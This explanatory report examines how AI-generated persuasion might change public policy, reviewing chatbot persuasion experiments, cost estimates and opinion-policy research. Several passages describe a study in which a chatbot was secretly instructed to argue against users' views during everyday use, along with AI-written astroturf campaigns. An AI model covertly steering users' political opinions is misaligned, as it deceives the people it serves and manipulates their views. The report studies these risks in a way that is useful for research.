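# Measuring the effect of AI-generated persuasion on policy

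## What is a policy effect, and how does it differ from a change of belief?

A policy effect of AI-generated persuasion is a change in what a public institution decides (a law, a regulation, a budget, a vote) that would not have happened without the persuasion. AI-generated persuasion is writing, speech or conversation that an AI system produces to change what someone thinks or does. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can discuss a tax with a voter for half an hour or write ten thousand different letters about it at very little cost. Researchers have studied their persuasive power mainly through survey experiments, in which people state an opinion, talk to a chatbot or read something it wrote, and then state their opinion again.

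A policy effect and a change of belief can each occur without the other. A chatbot might shift the survey answers of several thousand people on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, but no law changes if no legislature takes up the subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that one conversation can shift those answers a long way. Or a trade group might use a language model to flood a regional board with emails against a proposed rule, from people who already disliked it, and the board might drop the rule although no citizen has changed their mind. A vote by a California air district has raised that possibility. An opinion survey would show a large effect in the first case and none in the second.

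### From belief to policy

In an invented example, a city council is deciding whether to ban petrol leaf blowers, and somebody pays for an AI campaign to support the ban. The campaign could change several things, which form a rough ladder. The definitions of the lower rungs follow *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion* (Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2021).

| Rung | Meaning | In the leaf-blower case |
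|---|---|---|
| Belief | How probable a person thinks it is that something has some property | A resident comes to think that leaf blowers probably damage hearing |
| Attitude | How good or bad a person judges something to be | The resident now favours the ban |
| Action | What a person observably does | The resident emails the council |
| Intermediate outcome | A measurable step between message and policy | A petition arrives, the local paper runs a story, or a councillor announces support |
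| Policy outcome | A decision by an institution | The council passes, rejects or formally delays the ban |

A change on one rung tends to arrive smaller on the next. For the first step there is even a formula, which psychologists worked out in the 1960s and 1970s and which Albarracín and colleagues set out. If A is a premise and C a conclusion that partly rests on it, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A).

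Let A be "leaf blowers damage hearing" and C be "the ban would be a good thing". Suppose a resident would be 80% sure of C if A were true, and 40% sure if A were false, since the noise and smell would still be reasons for a ban. If the campaign raises the resident's belief in A from 50% to 70%, their confidence in C rises from 60% to 68%. The 20-point change in belief changes their judgement of the ban by only eight points because they have other reasons for and against it, which the campaign didn't change.

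The step from attitude to action is less predictable. Albarracín and colleagues describe attitudes as fairly good predictors of behaviour, in the sense that people who like the ban more than others do are also more likely to write to the council. It doesn't follow that a message which makes people like the ban more will also make them write. A message can also produce letters without changing any attitudes, by giving people who already agreed a reason to write. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) draws on an old distinction in political science between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilisation, which gets people who are already sympathetic to act. The ladder is therefore a way of sorting outcomes, and a campaign won't necessarily produce them in order.

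Measuring an effect on policy is harder still, because thousands of residents can answer a survey but the council votes only once. If the ban passes after the campaign, that is a policy outcome. Whether it is a policy *effect* depends on what the council would have done without the campaign. For a single yes-or-no decision, the effect is the chance that the ban passes with the campaign minus the chance that it passes without it. Nobody can observe both. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) calls for the same comparison in research on digital influence generally. It argues that narratives, networks and platform metrics are only intermediate variables until someone uses them to estimate what changed compared with what would probably have happened anyway.

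*The Breakout Scale*, by Ben Nimmo (Brookings, 2020), sorts online influence operations into six categories. An operation in Category One stays in one community on one platform. In Categories Two and Three it spreads to more communities and platforms, in Category Four mainstream media pick it up, and in Category Five celebrities or political candidates amplify it. An operation reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence. Analysts can apply the scale quickly because they use what they can see online and don't have to measure any change in the behaviour of the people targeted. But this makes it a weak measure of policy effect, because it records how far an operation spread, and a policy response could just as well be a crackdown on the operation as the outcome its organisers wanted.

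The scale also assumes that influence has to spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a later paper, argues that the scale works poorly for operations that don't need wide exposure, such as those that build relationships inside a community or use individual conversations with an AI. A persuasive exchange with one councillor's aide would score very low, even though it might decide the vote.

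### Six routes from a message to a policy

The most familiar way persuasion affects policy is through voters, who decide policy directly in ballot measures and choose the people who make it in elections. This generally requires changing voters' minds, but there is one large exception. A campaign can win without converting anyone if it brings its existing supporters to the polls or keeps the other side's supporters at home.

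Officials may also follow public opinion between elections, because they want to keep their seats or because they think it is their job. They act on *perceived* public opinion, meaning what they believe people want, which they infer from polls, letters, meetings and whoever happens to call them. If their perception is accurate, the public's views have to change before their decisions do. But their perception can also change while the public's views stay the same.

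A third route is to send messages straight to officials, which can work without any member of the public changing their mind. In a mass comment campaign, an organiser gets many people to send a public body comments on a proposed decision. This is an ordinary part of politics and is often done openly. Astroturfing means presenting an organised or paid campaign as if it were spontaneous public opinion. Identical wording used to be the easiest way to spot an organised campaign, but a language model can word every message differently.

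News coverage is a fourth way to affect policy. It can change opinions, but it can also set the agenda, which means influencing which issues get attention rather than what people think about them. Suppose most residents have disliked leaf blowers for years, but no councillor ever found the time to take up the issue. A run of stories in the local paper could get a ban onto the council's timetable, and it would pass because of opinions they already held.

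Fifth, a prominent person may repeat the message. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or other prominent figure that others use to form their own position. If the mayor repeats an AI-written claim about hearing loss, councillors from the mayor's party and residents who trust the mayor may adopt the same position. No member of the public has to change their mind first, though some may do so afterwards. A survey taken at the end could therefore show opinion and policy moving together and wrongly suggest that opinion moved first.

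The last route involves neither a campaign nor the public. Officials and their staff ask AI systems for help, and the answers may favour one option over another. This practice is already common. Staff in the US Congress use ChatGPT and other tools to summarise and analyse legislation, prepare for hearings and sort policy research, according to Сизов (2026), in *ChatGPT найчастіше використовують американські конгресмени*, a summary of CNBC reporting. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports that staffers also use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills. According to preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, cited by Rey (2026) in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, 88% of parliaments report some use of AI, and members and staff also use tools that their institutions have not approved. But using AI doesn't necessarily influence policy. A staffer who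 asks for a summary of a bill may get a fair one, and the figures don't separate summaries from advice.

Researchers who evaluate public-health campaigns faced a similar problem long before chatbots. Hornik and Yanovitzky (2003), in *Using Theory to Design Evaluations of Communication Campaigns*, distinguish an individual path, where people see the message and respond; a social path, where they talk about it with family and friends; and an institutional path, where the campaign's themes reach the press, the legislature or the courts. They warn that comparing people who saw more of the campaign with people who saw less can miss the second and third paths entirely. For example, if an anti-drunk-driving campaign leads to a new law, the law applies equally to drivers who saw the adverts and drivers who didn't, so comparing the two groups won't reveal its effect. Institutions also tend to respond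 more slowly than individuals, so a study that measures too early may miss the institutional effect.

### The chain of factors

For the routes that depend on many people acting, it helps to write the process as a multiplication:

change in the chance of the policy = N × r × p × a × s

Here N is the size of the intended audience, r is reach (the share of that audience who encounter the message), p is the share of those reached whom the message persuades, a is the share of those persuaded who then act, and s is how much each extra action changes the chance that the institution adopts the policy.

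In a city of 100,000 residents, the leaf-blower campaign might reach 20%, or 20,000 people. If it persuades 5% of them, or 1,000, and 2% of those email the council, the council receives 20 emails. If each email raises the chance of a ban by 0.1 percentage points, the campaign raises it by two percentage points in total.

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure p, or something close to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, object that this leaves out half of the process of persuading a voter, who has to receive a message before deciding whether to accept it. The omission matters because r may vary far more than p. A more skilful chatbot might double the share of listeners it wins over, but the audience for a piece of content can range from a dozen people to ten million. *AI out-persuades expert humans in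 text-based dialogue* (2026) argues that, for digital content in general, exposure tends to vary much more than persuasiveness per exposure, and so can matter more for mass persuasion.

The multiplication is exact only if each factor describes the people who came through the previous step. In practice, researchers take reach from one source and persuasiveness from another, often from paid volunteers who agreed to sit through a conversation. Suppose the campaign reaches 40% of residents in the northern half of the city, where nobody is open to the argument. In the southern half, 10% of residents are open to it, but the campaign reaches none of them. Multiplying the average reach of 20% by the average openness of 5% gives an estimate that 1% of the city changes its mind, when in fact nobody does.

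The last factor, s, varies the most. Twenty emails might decide the matter on a council split five to four but would be wasted on a unanimous one. The hundredth email presumably has less effect than the first.

A worse problem arises when the steps affect one another, because there is then no fixed set of factors to multiply. Suppose the 20 emails prompt a story in the local paper, which raises reach, and more residents write. A councillor notices and supports the ban. Her support is an elite cue, and some residents who had ignored the campaign now support the ban because she does. This is a cascade, a process in which each person's action makes others more likely to act, so that a small start can spread. Even if each email prompts only half of another on average, the original 20 grow to 40. Feedback can also reduce the effect. If the growing number of letters leads the council to learn that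 one company organised them, it may discount them all, which lowers s.

Politicians can deliberately shape the public opinion that influences policy, and when they do, opinion is no longer an independent input. *Polarization by Design (2025)* mathematically models an elite that needs a majority for its preferred policy and can pay to shift public support before the majority decides. AI makes persuasion cheaper, so the elite can more easily buy that shift.

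### Units

Studies of persuasion report results in different units, which can make the same finding look big or small. In a hypothetical experiment with 2,000 residents, researchers send an AI-written message about leaf blowers to 1,000 chosen at random and nothing to the other 1,000. Only 400 people open the message. Afterwards, 520 people in the first group support a leaf blower ban, compared with 500 in the second.

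Support is 52% in the group assigned to receive the message and 50% in the other, a difference of two *percentage points*. Headlines sometimes report this as a 4 *percent* increase, since 2 is 4% of 50. The two-point difference is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to receive the message, including on people who never opened it. If the message had no effect on the 600 people who didn't open it, the whole change came from the 400 who read it, and the average effect on them was 2 ÷ 0.4, or five percentage points.

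Many studies record answers on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and report the change in scale points or in *standard deviations*. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. For a yes-or-no question with half the public in favour, it equals 50 percentage points, so the effect here is 0.04 standard deviations. No single conversion rate applies to all questions, because the spread differs from one to another.

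Economists often prefer the persuasion rate, the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who received the message and were not already persuaded. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give it as

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

where y_T and y_C are the shares doing the thing in the treatment and control groups, e_T and e_C are the shares who got the message, and y_0 is the share who would have done it with no message. Applied to support for the ban, that is 100 × 0.02 / 0.4 × 1 / 0.5, or 10%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's own illustration is more dramatic: a mailer that raises turnout by a single percentage point has a persuasion rate of 50% if only a tenth of voters received it and 80% were going to vote anyway. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion (2018)* cautions that published rates of this kind may overstate the true effect, because people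 partly choose what they are exposed to.

So 2, 5, 10 and 0.04 are all correct results from one small experiment. For politics the first, the intent-to-treat effect, is usually the most useful, because a council faces the whole city and not only the residents who open their messages. This effect already accounts for reach, so anyone who puts it into the chain and multiplies by reach again adjusts for the unopened messages twice.

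## How much does AI persuasion move people, and how often does it reach them?

A single conversation in which a chatbot argues for or against a policy can move opinion on it by 10 or even 20 percentage points. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to have the conversation, so it doesn't show what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez and colleagues measured persuasion in both settings, in the same group of people, in the summer and autumn of 2026. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion during ordinary use had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

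### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, to stand in for ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group of 1,422 people, they gave the chatbot hidden instructions to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups, with 632 people, had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI inside a survey, while everyone else chatted with a bot about autumn.

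The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI) as an easy case because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up readily in talk about jobs or money. They also paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

| | Covert, over eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a three-question UBI scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
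| The same effect on a five-point answer scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on a yes-or-no version of one question, a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the passages about UBI in a persuasive conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

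The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the three-question scale and is not distinguishable from zero on the yes-or-no question. Weekly surveys detected no effect in any of the eight weeks.

These figures overstate what one side could gain by talking to everybody, because they count movement towards whichever side the chatbot took. A supporter who became less favourable to UBI and an opponent who became more favourable both count as successes, but a real campaign would argue for only one side. About a third of the participants opposed UBI at the start. The covert chatbot moved them towards it by 0.057 standard deviations, and the overt conversation moved them by 0.22. If a pro-UBI campaign moved those opponents by the same amounts and nobody else, average support across the whole sample would rise by about 0.02 standard deviations with the covert chatbot and 0.07 with the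 overt conversation.

Reach was a serious problem. The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had never encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered the subject at least once. Issues such as immigration and abortion would have offered even fewer openings, since they came up in 0.3% and 0.04% of conversations on the platform, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

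Perhaps, then, the covert effect was small simply because so many people never received the argument. Velez and colleagues tested this by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the share of people reached, as in the leaf-blower experiment. A mention of UBI doesn't always amount to an argument, so they counted the people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Being in the treated group raised that share by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people actually reached was

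0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only a fifth of 0.36. Only some people heard the argument, which explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap. The other factor of five comes from how little the argument moved those who heard it. If vaguer mentions of UBI also shifted some opinions, this estimate overstates the effect of each conversation that included the argument.

The effect may have been small because the messages were short and came as asides in conversations about something else. Some of it may also have faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the same division gives 0.14 standard deviations. But those people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is weak evidence of fading. More exposure didn't clearly increase the effect. The third of participants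 whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the effect on them was no larger.

Secrecy alone doesn't seem to prevent persuasion. In a pilot on the same platform, researchers paid participants to discuss social media's effects on mental health with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to defend those effects. It moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot. About 0.10 remained after three weeks, and the effect was no longer detectable after nine. Hidden persuasion worked reasonably well when people spent a conversation on the topic, but they rarely did so in ordinary use.

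### What a full conversation can do

When people finish a conversation with an AI, it persuades them more than a written message from the same AI. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about nine.

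Chatbots are also now more persuasive than campaign adverts, at least in surveys. In experiments from late 2024 and early 2025, Chen and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. Chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, and a video advert raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage the figures were about 14 and 6, but this comparison is less reliable because the advert failed to display. The researchers instead used an estimate from the earlier experiments, adjusted for differences between the samples.

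Video adverts are an easy benchmark for AI to beat because viewers can't argue with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used a harder benchmark, comparing AI systems with human persuaders in live text conversations about UK policies. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

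| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about the same as the coached debaters |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 points |

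The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. But a text chat with a stranger suits an AI unusually well. Canvassers normally work face to face, and the experiments can't show how an AI would compare with a neighbour canvassing in person.

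Voters' choices between candidates can be harder to shift. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure. In the US presidential experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 0-to-100 preference scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. This doesn't mean that 3.9% of them switched.

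Lin and colleagues found that chatbots changed how people said they would vote less in the US than in Canada and Poland. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the gaps were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Each gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so one chatbot alone has a smaller effect. For example, support for Harris was 2.1 points higher after the pro-Harris conversation than before it. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the US effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than he would expect from video adverts.

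These are stated intentions that nobody checked against actual votes. As Nature Asia (2025) points out, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that the effects would carry over to a real campaign.

Most of the change in attitudes fades, which matters because legislatures take months to make decisions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found 36% to 42% of the effect still present after one month. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a 13-point gain had shrunk to about five points after five weeks, a similar proportion. The comparison with expert humans had the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

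### Getting people to act

An action can last longer than the opinion that led to it. For example, a signature stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest. Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults to test whether chatbots could prompt such actions. A chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the welfare of pigs. To sign, they had to give their name and email address to the organisation behind the petition. A control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political, such as recycling.

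The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave an additional 4.9% of their study bonus to the organisation. The effect on effort was the weakest. Participants could raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot clicked an average of 2.3 more times than the control group. This difference was no longer detectable when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

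Chatbots that changed more minds did not reliably collect more signatures. Across the first experiment's 15 conditions, which combined five AI models with three kinds of prompt, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies compared in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed detectably from zero.

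However, these correlations rest on only fifteen and eight data points, so they can't establish much. By the standard formula, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. For an 80% chance of detecting a relationship, the true correlation would have had to be about 0.67 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. Random error in each condition's results also pulls the observed correlation towards zero. The experiments could easily have missed a moderate link between changing minds and getting signatures.

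A very strong link between attitude change and signing is less likely. Across the same 15 conditions, how much people said they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with how far their attitudes moved, so the design could detect a close relationship where there was one. Comparing prompts directly gives better evidence, because each comparison draws on hundreds or thousands of people. In the first experiment, telling the chatbot to provide information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but signing rose by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second, the information strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that let the model mix all the techniques.

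The correlations compare versions of a chatbot, all of which got more signatures than the control conversation, so they don't mean that people who changed their minds refused to sign. But they suggest that ranking chatbots by their effect on opinion may give the wrong ranking for collecting signatures.

The likely reason is the difference between persuasion and mobilisation. Attitudes moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition before, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. This analysis was exploratory, but Lin and colleagues found something similar in the US election. Chatbots changed candidate preferences mainly among the other side's voters. They raised the stated likelihood of voting among their own side's supporters, by 2.6 points for the pro-Trump chatbot and 2.4 points for the pro-Harris one, but didn't detectably change it among the other side's.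 The pattern was less clear in Canada, where neither chatbot detectably raised its own side's likelihood of voting on average.

In the leaf-blower example, a chatbot could collect several hundred signatures from residents who already wanted the ban while hardly changing the share of residents who want it. A councillor who took the petition as a sign of growing support would be wrong.

The petition experiments share the main weakness of the opinion studies. The researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot and showed them the petition as soon as they finished. Signing also took little effort. Writing a personal letter to a legislator or attending a hearing takes much more, and the clicking task gives some reason to doubt that the effect would extend to these actions.

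### The price of a listener

The receive-accept model, which the political scientist John Zaller set out in 1992, covers two factors that determine whether a message affects policy, namely how many people it reaches and how well it persuades them. In experiments that pay participants, the message reaches close to 100% of them. Chen and colleagues tried to find out what reaching people costs a real campaign.

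They started from the five-point effect that remained after five weeks, which was about the same for the chatbot and for a video of a person arguing the same case. Then they recruited people to talk to a chatbot in three ways:

- Adverts on Meta's platforms, with no payment for talking, cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the AI. If one conversation in 20 wins a lasting convert, each convert costs $74.
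- Meta adverts that offered $1 for a conversation brought the cost down to $2.64, or $53 per convert.
- Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per convert.

To estimate the cost of conventional campaigning, Chen and colleagues used YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip, which cost $50 per thousand views, or five cents per view. They assumed that an advert has only 1% as much effect in the real world as in a survey, where people have to pay attention. This reduces the five-point effect to 0.05 points, or one convert per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100 per convert.

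AI looks cheaper than the adverts, at $48 to $74 against $100, but this ranking depends almost entirely on how Chen and colleagues discounted the two. As they acknowledge, they applied the 99% discount to the adverts and none to the chatbot. The 1% that remains was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals, and the median was 14%.

| Share of the survey effect that survives in the real world | Cost per convert, adverts | Cost per convert, chatbot |
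|---|---|---|
| Adverts 1%, chatbot 100% (Chen and colleagues' assumption) | $100 | $48–$74 |
| Adverts 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48–$74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| Both 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |

At these prices, the chatbot is more cost-effective than adverts only if adverts keep less than about 2% of their survey effect while the chatbot keeps all of its own. Better models reduce the chatbot's costs, but not enough to change this. If a chatbot is one and a half times as persuasive as an advert, as Chen, Kalla and Le found on immigration, the costs in the chatbot column fall by a third.

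There is a case for assuming that adverts do very little. The standard reference on campaign contact, a 2018 article by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman based on 49 field experiments, concluded that such contact has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Chen and colleagues cite it to justify their low figure, and Kalla also worked on their study and the UBI experiment. His earlier result is a good reason to discount survey effects heavily, but it applies to chatbots as well. If decades of campaign contact in various forms persuaded few people outside the laboratory, the claim that a new form persuades more should require evidence.

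The number of people a chatbot can reach also limits its effect. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering a dollar, 73 (under 1%) sent the chatbot more than one message. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes. That estimate again assumes the effect is as large outside the survey as in it. Applying the experts' median discount reduces it to about 8,000. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain at most 5,500 votes.

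### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

The case that paid experiments exaggerate everyday influence is strong. The kind of participant seems to matter. Before launching their platform, Velez and colleagues tested a single conversation about UBI on Prolific. It moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one AI model and 0.82 with another, compared with the 0.36 they later found among voters recruited by email. Regular survey-takers may be easier to persuade, though the two groups weren't randomly assigned. Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

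However, the covert chatbot was designed to persuade cautiously. A company that wanted to change opinion could have its chatbot raise the subject more often or draw on slanted sources. It could also train the model to persuade, rather than just instructing it to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that such training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The participants had also used their chatbot for a month and knew that they might encounter persuasive material, whereas real users may have relied on the same chatbot for years.

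Velez and colleagues reply that pushing harder would make users notice the persuasion. Even the restrained version left users slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased, and 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. A separate AI model that predicts which answers people will like also scored its replies higher than openly persuasive ones. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence that more obvious persuasion would lose a company business is weak. Participants who used the covert chatbot sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to keep chatting, so the experiment couldn't really show whether annoyed customers would leave.

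Being detected also matters less to some persuaders than to others. A company with millions of customers has a reputation to protect, but a campaign that texts its own supporters and asks them to sign a petition has no need to hide what it is doing. It can choose people who already agree, who provided most of the extra signatures in the petition experiments, and it can start the conversation instead of waiting for the subject to come up. Its results would depend on how many people reply and keep talking, which none of these experiments measured.

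## Does a shift in public opinion change the law?

Suppose an AI campaign raises support for a policy by one percentage point across the United States. In the best-known data on the subject, a policy with one more point of support is about half a percentage point more likely to become law. Part of that difference probably doesn't come from officials responding to the public. In a close referendum, where voters decide directly, the same one-point shift could matter more than ten times as much.

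### Measuring the slope

To estimate how policy follows opinion, political scientists collect a large number of proposed policies. For each one they find a poll showing how many people supported it, check whether the government adopted it, and fit a line through the results:

chance of adoption = α + β × support

Here α sets the height of the line, and β is the opinion-policy slope, the difference in the chance of adoption for each extra percentage point of public support. Matsusaka (2025) uses an equation of this form for individual legislators and calls β their responsiveness. If legislators ignored what citizens wanted, β would be zero.

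In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. They used the answers to estimate support among middle-income people and affluent people at the 90th percentile of income, whose households received about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the government made the change within four years of the poll.

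Policy changes that a narrow majority wanted happened about 30% of the time, and those that 80% of the public wanted happened about 43% of the time. Even a proposal with overwhelming support was more likely to fail than to pass. Gilens and Page attribute this to the many points at which American institutions let someone block a law. A campaign to prevent a change therefore starts with an advantage over a campaign to bring one about.

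Gilens and Page then put all three groups into one regression to estimate how each group's preferences were associated with adoption, holding the other two groups' preferences constant. The chance of adoption rose from 18% when a fifth of affluent people supported a change to 45% when four-fifths did. It rose from 16% to 47% as interest groups went from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. For people on middle incomes, it stayed at about 30% however many of them wanted the change. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. But the whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so whether a proposal is adopted depends mostly on factors outside the model.

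### Whose opinion counts?

Other political scientists have disputed that conclusion ever since. The main difficulty is that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. Across the 1,779 questions, the correlation between their preferences was 0.78. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, cites this overlap to challenge the claim that the regression reveals each group's causal influence. When two groups usually agree, any estimate of their separate influence depends heavily on the cases where they differ.

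Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, looked at those cases and found that policy ended up about where it would have if officials had followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. This can happen because two groups can support a policy to different degrees and still rank policies in the same order. If 80% of the affluent and 70% of the middle class want one policy, while 30% and 20% want another, a government that passes only the first does what most people in both groups want. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that policy doesn't match middle-class preferences often enough for the middle class to be satisfied. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that he had never claimed the middle class was consistently satisfied.

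The newest objection is statistical. Gilens reported in 2005 that, on issues where income groups disagreed, policy was almost unrelated to what low- and middle-income Americans wanted. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research* that looking only at those issues introduced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within separate groups shrinks or reverses when researchers pool the groups.

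An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that among policies the affluent like more than middle-income people do, those with 40% middle-income support pass 30% of the time and those with 50% support pass 40% of the time. Among policies the affluent like less than middle-income people do, those with 60% middle-income support pass 30% of the time and those with 70% support pass 40% of the time. Within each group, ten more points of support go with a pass rate ten points higher. When the two groups are pooled, the fitted difference is only two points.

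Enns also rejects the popular reading of Gilens and Page's study as proof that the rich rule. But Gilens and Page's main regression used all 1,779 questions, including those on which income groups agreed, so this selection problem doesn't obviously explain their result.

### What one point of support is worth

In Gilens and Page's figures, a 28-point rise in public support, from a "narrow majority" (assumed here to be 52%) to 80%, goes with a rise of roughly 13 points in the chance of adoption.

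13 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.46

If support rises by one point, the chance of adoption rises from 30% to about 30.5%. A campaign would have to raise support by that much on more than 200 policies to expect one extra law.

The result depends on who changes their mind.

| Who becomes one point more favourable | Figures used | Rise in the chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The public in general | 30% to 43%, over 28 points of support | 0.46 points |
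| Affluent people only | 18% to 45%, over 60 points | 0.45 points |
| Middle-income people only | About 30% throughout | Close to zero |

The estimate for middle-income people is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% interval would give an effect of only about 0.1 points, assuming the scales for the two income groups are comparable. The dispute over Gilens and Page therefore matters most for a campaign that persuades middle-income people but not the affluent. If a campaign persuades people at all income levels, the effect is about half a point whichever side of the dispute is right.

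All of these figures rest on several assumptions:

- The slope is causal, so that raising support for a policy really does make officials more likely to adopt it.
- The relationship is a straight line over the range used.
- The policy resembles the federal proposals that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002.
- Officials respond to support that a chatbot created as they would to any other support.
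- Opponents don't run a campaign of their own.
- The extra support lasts until the government decides, which could take years.

The last assumption is especially likely to be false for AI persuasion, since more than half of a conversation's effect disappears within about a month. If 40% of the one-point gain remained when Congress took up the subject, the chance of adoption would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

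### Why the slope isn't an effect

A slope compares popular policies with unpopular ones. It doesn't show what would happen if somebody made a particular policy more popular.

When voters adopt their positions from political elites, polls and laws can match even if the polls didn't influence the laws. Events can also change both public opinion and the law. After a bank collapses, voters and legislators may separately decide that banks need stricter rules.

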